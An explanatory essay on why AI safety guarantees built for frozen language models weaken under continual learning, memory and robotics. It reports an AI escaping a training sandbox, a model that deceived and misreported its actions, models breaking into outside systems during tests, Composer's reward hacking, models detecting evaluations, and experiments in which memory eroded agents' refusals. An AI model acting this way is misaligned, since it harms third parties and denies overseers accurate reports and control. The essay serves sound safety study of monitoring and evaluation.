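# Designing AI safety guarantees that hold when the architecture changes

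## What do today's safety methods assume about the AI they are applied to?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its makers did not intend. Companies developed most of their current safety methods for one kind of system, the large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Such a model runs in a data centre, stays the same from day to day and gives its output to a person, so engineers could take these conditions for granted. The conditions may not hold when someone applies the same methods to a robot or to a program that keeps learning after its release.

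### How a language model reaches its users

A neural network is in effect a very long formula. Training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, which determine its behaviour. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word fragment in a very large body of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. The resulting model writes fluently, but it will complete instructions for making poison as readily as a soup recipe. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which answers are better. Then they stop adjusting the weights, run safety tests and release the model to the public.

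The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces current practice to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen, conversations with users don't change its weights. Developers update a model by training a new version and testing it before it replaces the old one. Users therefore interact with the same checkpoint, or saved version, that went through the safety tests, and the test results stay valid until the next update. Outsiders mostly take this on trust, since companies disclose little about how often they change a model.

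### The layers of safety

Preference training comes earliest. People, or another model working from written principles, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to those judgments and adjust the language model's weights until its answers score well. If the raters prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse. Because the raters judged text, the model has learned which texts to decline. Declining is safe only because the system outputs nothing but text. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen cannot make the situation safe just by stopping. The refusal behavior also depends on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so changing those weights can remove it.

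Tests before release measure what the frozen model can do and what it tends to do. Evaluators request help with weapons, try to trick the model into misbehaving, and give it simulated jobs that contain temptations. The British government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Cybersecurity tests usually leave out the safeguards that ship with the released product. Anthropic's models ran without them in such tests, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is reasonable because the tests aim to measure the model's underlying ability, but it means that separate evidence is needed that the safeguards work.

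One of those safeguards is the text guard, a separate model that screens requests or answers and flags harmful ones. Making a guard stricter stops more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that letting very little dangerous biology through means blocking a good deal of legitimate biology. Guards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk report, highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month classifier gap in its chemical and biological safeguards. Relying on text guards means assuming that harm can be recognized in the text going into or coming out of the model. It also means assuming, less obviously, that the model's weights stay fixed.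 *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers calibrate output filters on the released checkpoint, so a guard's settings suit the model as it was at release.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read it for signs of a harmful plan. This method works only if the model reasons in words and those words reflect what it is actually computing. A model that worked through the same steps in internal vectors of numbers (latent reasoning) would leave nothing to read. A developer can also weaken this method without changing the architecture. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model learns to write that, and its written reasoning can become uninformative. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among that report's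 disclosures that Anthropic had exposed the chain of thought to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot".

Human approval holds an action until someone agrees to it, such as a programmer reviewing a proposed code change or a customer confirming a payment. This safeguard assumes that the person actually checks, and has enough time, enough understanding and an honest account of what the system has done. Time is already short. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reported that Anthropic told prospective investors in its share filing that agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could alter code, break into other systems or complete financial transactions before anyone can intervene effectively.

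As a last resort, the company can withdraw access by closing an account, halting a run or taking the model offline. According to TRT Haber, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Withdrawing access works because the model runs on the developer's servers, and only if the harm is slow or reversible enough to leave time to undo it. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet connection, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. A response this slow may be tolerable for an unauthorised chat, but it would give no protection if the model were controlling a vehicle or a robot arm.

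Running the model on company servers also gives the company records of what the model did. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 stored transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It later found a fourth incident in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the initial pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody could run that search on a model whose records stay on its customers' machines.

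| Layer | What it does | What it assumes | A design that lacks this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training and refusals | Shapes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests | Text in and out; frozen weights | A robot, whose harm lies in its movements; a model that keeps learning |
| Tests before release | Measure the evaluated checkpoint | Frozen weights | A model that keeps learning |
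| Text guards | Screen requests and answers | Text in and out | A model that outputs motor commands |
| Reading the chain of thought | Looks for harmful plans in the written reasoning | Readable reasoning | A model that reasons in internal vectors |
| Human approval | Holds an action until someone agrees to it | A person who checks | A system that acts faster than anyone can review |
| Withdrawal of access | Closes accounts, halts runs, takes models offline | The developer's servers; time to undo | A model on board a device, acting on the physical world |

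Some who rely on such assumptions state them openly. Google DeepMind, for example, bases its safety plan on the premise that the current way of building AI will continue. Laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them depend on a similar assumption.

### Designs that depart from the pattern

In continual learning, a system keeps learning from its own use after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change takes place. Within a conversation, a model accumulates information across turns and loses it when the session ends. With a stored memory, the system writes to an external store, such as notes about a user or a file of skills it has worked out, and reads from it in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. At the level of the weights, experience changes the network itself, and the change persists.

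AI systems already widely adapt through conversation and stored memory, while changing their weights after release is still mostly a research topic. If a stored document leads a system astray, someone can delete it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. Evaluators want frozen weights so that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee this, because a memory that fills up over months can also change behaviour. The assumption in the table's row on testing is therefore already under some strain in ordinary products.

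A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands for a robot. It shares much of its machinery with a language model, and the instruction may be an ordinary sentence. Neuromorphic hardware changes the chip rather than the task. Ordinary AI chips fetch the weights from memory and do arithmetic on them, while neuromorphic chips compute with brain-like units that exchange brief pulses, and often keep memory and computation in the same place.

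### What counts as a guarantee

A strict guarantee consists of a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and the degree of confidence that it holds when the assumptions do. For a payment system run by an AI agent, the property might be that no money goes to an account outside an approved list. The assumptions might be that every payment passes through one small checking program and that nobody tampers with the list. If engineers have proved the checking program correct, they can be as confident in the property as they are in those assumptions, whatever kind of AI proposes the payments. To find out whether a new design breaks the guarantee, they can check whether each assumption still holds.

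A test result covers only the cases somebody tried. Statistics can turn it into a guarantee, but only with extra assumptions, and even then the guarantee can be weak. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent test requests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 10,000 tests without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still produce up to about 300 harmful answers daily.

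That bound also depends on requests in real use resembling those in the test, and an attacker searching for the one phrasing that works will make sure they don't. The model must also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, and the model in use must be the one that was tested. Continual learning violates this last condition because it changes the model after the test, and increasing *n* cannot fix that.

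### How far the evidence goes for present models

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed public evidence about the safety of frozen language models, so its reports are a reasonable place to look for something close to a guarantee. Part of its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The main claims use graded terms. Strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

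That last claim rests on four supporting claims, each weaker than the conclusion. Experience with earlier Anthropic models and the results of the company's alignment assessment each make hidden misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the particular training these models received each make it somewhat unlikely. Together, these claims can support a stronger conclusion, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. A new architecture looks like such a reason, because experience with earlier models and training experiments is evidence about a new model only so far as the new model resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

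METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had proved adequate. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change.

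The property (no catastrophe) probably holds, but this depends mostly on the assumption that the models cannot yet do enough damage, which will eventually stop being true. That assumption also does not support any row of the table, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be safe without any layers.

METR's reviews of a separate part of the reports, on AI that automates research and development, had similar results. METR (2026) at first judged that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. In November, after METR had been given far more access to internal data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company and METR were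 assessing the same unchanged models and still could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic's share filing concedes that monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that models able to manipulate their own evaluations could lead the company to deploy systems whose behaviour it cannot adequately verify.

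### How much hangs on the check before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October, because the model had failed the company's internal safety and alignment standards. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and in some cases did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint reports that in other tests it continued a project without asking the user's permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, but did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation. These two results may well be connected, since a model that persists through obstacles can come to treat a missing permission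 as another obstacle.

The check worked here because the traits were already present in a fixed model, which OpenAI's staff could examine at leisure before anyone outside depended on it. Later layers of protection handle these traits badly. Human approval, for example, gives little protection against a model that misreports its work if the approver relies on the model's own account. If the same traits had emerged from learning a month after release, no check would have been scheduled to catch them.

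Anthropic's decision to hold back new models depended more on its safeguards than on the models themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the launches were postponed because safeguards were too weak to prevent potential misuse. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos-class models, which it had in February 2026 but, according to Amodei, kept from general release until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. The company has now also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*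 reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Both companies gave up something commercially valuable. This partly answers thezvi's complaint, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the big laboratories all test before release but the tests may have no consequences, though each company set its own standard and judged its own model against it. A check at release also comes too late for anything that happens earlier. OpenAI's model reached the public chatbot during training, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during evaluations. Anthropic's new measures partly address this, since it will try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next ones. METR (2026), in its June progress report, described assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed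 as the current standard, and found regular assessments of a whole company's systems much more promising.

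## What happens to safety training and test results when a model keeps learning?

Most AI models in use in December 2026 still have frozen weights, and only the text they are given changes. A few products already adjust their models' weights in response to what users do. In experiments, changing the text alone has been enough to weaken a model's refusals.

### What learns from use today

ChatGPT and Claude store memory by condensing past conversations into a profile of the user, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load a project file, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) compares these aids to the notebooks of a patient who can no longer form memories and relies on rereading them. Knoche wrote at the start of the year that no frontier model could learn by updating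 its weights, and this still appears to be true of general-purpose models.

The best documented exception is a specialised product. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

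0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so a model that maximises reward will speak up only when it has a better than one-in-four chance of being right. To move the weights, Cursor uses the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · R(*s*, *a*)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π(*a* | *s*, θ) for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and R for the reward. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for actions taken by the version of the model that is being updated, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which leaves little time for a slow safety review between versions.

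In March 2026 Cursor described doing much the same with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns billions of tokens from user sessions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through test suites to catch regressions, and releases it, as often as every five hours. Each version stays fixed while people use it, so Cursor still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys, but does so several times a day. At that pace, Cursor would release 67 versions during the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying before it uses new models internally. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, rates Composer 2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, although the live updates that Cursor documented were to the older Composer 1.5.

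Makers of general models have several reasons to hold back from continual learning. One set of weights can serve many customers at once, and Knoche points out that updating a separate set for each customer would lose that saving. Knoche expected the first uses to be updates that a company computes offline and shares among all its users, which is close to what Cursor does. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a learning model could behave differently for different users. A test of one customer's copy would then be weak evidence about another's. Hostile users could also easily make a model racist if it learned from every reaction, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* observes.

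Some research prototypes learn by changing their weights. Google's Titans has a small memory module that adjusts itself during use whenever the input is surprising, while the core model stays fixed. In Hope, its successor, almost all the weights can change, some quickly and some slowly. Both are tiny. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights, and the largest version of Hope that Google trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Continual learning may also be unnecessary. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model might instead hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can take in at once.

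*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on the Alignment Forum's sister sites, considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will sell agents whose weights can drift without limit, but plausible that they will use such agents internally and release tested snapshots. Weights can also change without anyone at the company planning it. In a laboratory test reported in TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, an agent told to fix an application retrained the underlying model, which then lost a refusal it had been trained to give.

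### How learning can undo a refusal

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so training it on a new task can disrupt them. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, the model loses an old skill entirely. Researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

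The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a milder case, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators correctly find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and follows standard security guidelines when it writes code. Security researchers then start discussing vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from them, and after some months the finding about limited help is out of date. This is capability drift, which neither the company nor the researchers intended.

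Refusal erosion comes from how people react to being refused. Some users tell CodeBot that they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Most of them are telling the truth, say 98 out of every 100. If CodeBot gives in, all 100 are satisfied, including the two who now have working malware. All the feedback is favourable, because the people the malware will harm are not there to give any. A model trained on satisfaction will therefore learn to give in, even if nobody attacks it.

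Learning from users pushes a model towards doing more only if the harm falls on someone else. Cursor's Tab model instead made 21 per cent fewer suggestions after training on users' reactions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Useless suggestions annoy the users who rate them, so the model learned to make fewer, but learning from users does not protect third parties.

CodeBot might also learn to tell when it is being tested, since evaluators write more formally and probe more systematically than ordinary customers. It would then behave more carefully in tests than with customers, and a repeat of the original evaluation might find no problems.

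Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the pretraining data. This works less well if the model can acquire it later. A developer could also filter what the model learns after release, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this would be difficult. When a customer fine-tunes a model today, the whole dataset passes through the developer's filters at once, whereas an attacker could feed a continually learning agent one innocuous-looking item at a time.

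The same essay uses the term "last-mover advantage" for what refusals, filters and release tests all lose when a model keeps learning. At present, the developer does its safety work last, and nothing changes the weights afterwards. If the model keeps learning in use, the last changes come from customers' data, which the developer did not choose. Testing becomes less effective even if only the memory changes. Automated tools can test a frozen model in thousands of scenarios, but an agent may accumulate months of notes about events that led to one another, and evaluators would struggle to fabricate a similar history before release.

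### Experiments in which models trained themselves

CodeBot is hypothetical, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of real models before and after they had learned from their own activity. One group had been trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model makes up coding tasks and then trains on its attempts to solve them. All four models in this group, with 7 or 14 billion weights, gave fewer safe answers after the training, even where the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers then ran 200 steps of the training on two 7-billion-weight models, tested their safety every ten steps, and found a gradual decline with no single step responsible.

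Some of these were base models, which have had no preference training. They had little trained caution to lose, so their decline is poor evidence about products like Claude. SEAgent, which operates a computer, is better evidence because it started from a model that had been through preference training. Before it trained on its own failures, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on phishing links.

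Shao and colleagues also tried to restore safety with a short round of safety training after the self-training. This raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the self-training. It is hard to tell whether anything similar happens in commercial products. The gains Jackson and colleagues report for Composer concern usefulness: edits that stay in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and replies came 10.3 per cent faster. These measures would not show whether the model had become more willing to write malware.

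Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its makers wanted. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued a malformed command, so Composer learned to issue them when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed and corrected both. The company argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. This is convincing for lazy or evasive coding, but relying on real users would not help with a flaw that they like.

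### Experiments with memory alone

A model's refusals can weaken even when its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese open-weight model, three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it write down the strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

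In another of their experiments, agents learned a shortcut from memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. Seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always behaved safely without the history, but in most cases they acted against the interests of the user or the business when they had it. In one case, a medical agent that had received good ratings for soothing replies told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, the experiment shows that models can fall for such patterns but doesn't measure how often the patterns arise.

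A simulated service agent became unsafe without being scripted to do so. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This result comes from one simulation, tested with ten questions at a time, but if safety can collapse within ten rounds, monthly re-testing may catch the problem too late.

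A larger study separates the effect of memory more carefully. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models only harmless tasks to learn from, on realistic websites and in a simulated household. The system condensed successful work into short lessons, stored them, and added the three most relevant ones to the prompt for each new task. The weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and recorded what percentage they carried out, before and after the memory was in place:

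| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Other harmful web tasks | Hazardous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
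| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 figures went up, though some only slightly, and a pattern this uniform is hard to attribute to chance. The models are about a year old or more, however.

Long prompts can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control with a second memory system, one that goes on adding lessons as the agent works. They removed the lessons and padded the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o, which had carried out 37 per cent of the harmful browser tasks without memory and 51 per cent with it, carried out 38 per cent with the padding. The lessons themselves were therefore responsible. (The padding included extra clarifications and constraints, which may have made some models a little more careful: Claude did better with it on the household tasks than it had at the start.)

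The lessons were all about getting things done. One was, in effect, to focus on the main goal and avoid distractions. That is sensible advice for finding a lamp, but for a hazardous task, such as pouring water over an alarm clock and switching it on, following it means pressing ahead. The more lessons the system retrieved, the more harmful tasks the agent carried out.

Some of this loss of safety comes from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious. Human annotators looked at the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, they attributed between 18 and 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, to formatting. The agent had previously failed to produce a usable plan, and it learned how from the memory. The danger to the user is the same either way, but the distinction matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, because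 better refusal training would not have preserved safety that depended on incompetence.

The longest run covered more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B. The model's rate of carrying out harmful tasks rose from about 52 per cent to over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level. If each measurement used all 657 of the study's web test cases, the sampling error on each rate is nearly 4 points either way, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The run is therefore stronger evidence that the problem does not go away by itself than that it keeps getting worse.

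Real agents also receive harmful requests and can remember refusing them. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals to GPT-4o's store, the rise in harmful behaviour was largely prevented, but the agent did worse at harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agent less safe. An operator can shift the balance between harmful behaviour and needless refusals by choosing what the agent remembers, but no mixture of memories in these experiments eliminated both.

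### Could a model's values change?

An agent that keeps learning might forget to refuse harmful requests, but a deeper worry is that its goals might change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways this could happen, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The first route is uncontrolled generalisation. During ordinary training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. In use, the model trains on whatever job it has, and that job may reward bad behaviour. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Bad behaviour can also spread to unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment, where the model was trained only on a narrow fault such as insecure code. Most parts of this route have been observed: the gaming in Composer, the lost refusals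 in SEAgent, and the refund habit. But a bad habit in one kind of work is not yet a change in general aims, and nobody has shown the whole sequence in a deployed product.

Reflection is the second route. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term value systematisation for an agent's coming to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. An example is a person who starts with common moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring only about total welfare. A model told to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where these values conflict, and might resolve them by ranking one above the others. Developers may even encourage such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the model's intended character, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. A model without memory loses any conclusion it reaches when the conversation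 ends, but a learning agent could keep that conclusion and act on it for months.

This remains conjecture, and according to the essay, several other researchers disagree about whether reflection would have this effect. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The reply is that the agent must at least question its subgoals, and might then come to question its main goals too. That is possible, but the experiments with memory are not evidence about it. The agents in those experiments became more compliant, which is nearly the opposite of rethinking their instructions.

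Values might also spread between copies of an agent. If thousands of copies share one memory or one stream of weight updates, something one copy writes down can influence the rest. The essay takes up Alex Mallen's argument that the most worrying values are also the most likely to spread, because only a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on. A weak form of this has already occurred through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring up the same persona in other people's conversations. Coding agents working on the same project already share files such as CLAUDE.md, but the direct spread of harmful values through these files is so far only a prediction.

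How serious these problems become depends on how much the system can change from the evaluated checkpoint and on whether people can read what it has learned. The next section covers methods for limiting that change.

### What continual learning might do for safety

The most obvious gain is faster correction. A developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could retrain it within hours, instead of adding another line to its instructions and waiting for the next model. Cursor's repairs to Composer are a real example, though one that involved coding habits. The evidence is less encouraging for refusals, which the extra safety training did little to restore in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The essay on continual learning leaves open whether a method that teaches skills well will teach values equally well.

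An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, provided it is honest. At present, a model's reasoning often drops out of its context before anyone asks for an explanation.

If an agent stores what it has learned as ordinary text, a person or another model can read it, which nobody can do with a change to the weights. A reviewer would catch a note recommending refunds to everyone, but probably not the lessons in the study by Zhao and colleagues, because each of those entries was harmless on its own.

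## Can a system that keeps learning be tested and kept within limits?

If reading what a system has learned doesn't reveal the danger, evaluators have to watch how it behaves as it learns. Ideally they would repeat the safety tests after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that update often and differently for each user. They propose instead to test a sample of the ways a system's behaviour could develop, and to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

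### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

A learning system's internal state consists of its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. This state is far too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses requests. Each experience changes the state and may change the profile, and the sequence of profiles is the system's trajectory.

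Evaluators would collect trajectories in a sandbox, a closed environment where a copy of the system works through many sessions and learns as it would in real use. They can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning to run safety tests. For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, evaluators might run each of 100 copies through six months of simulated customer sessions and test each copy every simulated week to see how often it agrees to write malware. If four copies ended up unsafe, the evaluators would have a rough estimate of the risk and a record of the experiences that made those copies unsafe.

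Learning has to stop during tests because the system could otherwise learn from them. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model which takes the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them. Evaluators who test only at the end of each task also miss the "stability gap", a temporary loss of old skills when a network starts on new material, which De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) identified in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before the system learns something, straight afterwards, and again after a later update. It considers this stronger evidence than a single score at the end of a long history.

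The sandbox records can then serve as training data for a predictive monitor, which forecasts a system's future profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. The monitor should report how uncertain its forecasts are, and raise an alarm when a trajectory becomes hard to predict or looks like the work of an attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a modest working example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation.

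Some of the infrastructure for testing systems that keep learning exists. *SCLATE* (2026) runs agents across many sessions, preserves their state when the software restarts, and records every call to the model. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests systems on sequences of tasks in which the environment can change partway through. It gives higher scores to systems that learn well from experience, so a safety evaluator would still have to add tests for what else they learn.

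### Why a forecast might fail

A monitor depends on similar systems developing in similar ways when they have similar experiences. Chaotic systems don't, because small differences between them grow exponentially, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Suppose the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubles every ten updates. A difference of one part in a million would then be about a million times larger after 200 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible in learning AI systems, whose updates are highly non-linear, but they present this as an open empirical question.

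A system may also have several attractors, regions of behaviour that draw in nearby trajectories and hold them. CodeBot might settle into caution with most groups of users and into compliance with a few. If the sandbox simulates only users who lead it to caution, every run will end that way and the evaluators will never see the compliant outcome. Stored memories could create an attractor by reinforcing themselves, which may be what happened to the service agent that learned to grant refunds. An attacker can search for inputs that push a system into a bad region, and the system may stay there after the attacker has left.

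One pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one surprising run is enough to reveal another attractor, but no number of well-behaved runs rules out either. Each run counts as only one sample, no matter how many questions the evaluators ask during it. If 100 independent runs all end well, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a bad ending is below about 3 per cent. This bound applies only to experiences like those in the sandbox.

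Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections to their proposed sandbox. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true, but say that only experiments of the kind they propose could settle it. Another is that output filters are enough. They reply that filters will still catch clearly harmful text but may miss newly learned abilities, or detect them too late. A third is that evaluators already fine-tune models before release to see what they could become. They respond that this ignores the particular experiences a system will have in use. These are fair answers, but they establish only that the sandbox would be informative, since it samples possible futures without setting a limit on them.

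Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers limit how a system learns so that its behaviour is easier to forecast. Developers could use a contractive update rule, which makes two copies of a system more alike whenever they have the same experience. If each update shrinks the difference between the copies by 1 per cent, only about 13 per cent of it remains after 200 updates, and long forecasts become possible. Developers could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures would be voluntary.

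### How quickly a test result goes out of date

By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for that checkpoint and that mix of inputs. If the system goes on learning, the evaluators need to know how far each update can move its outputs. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

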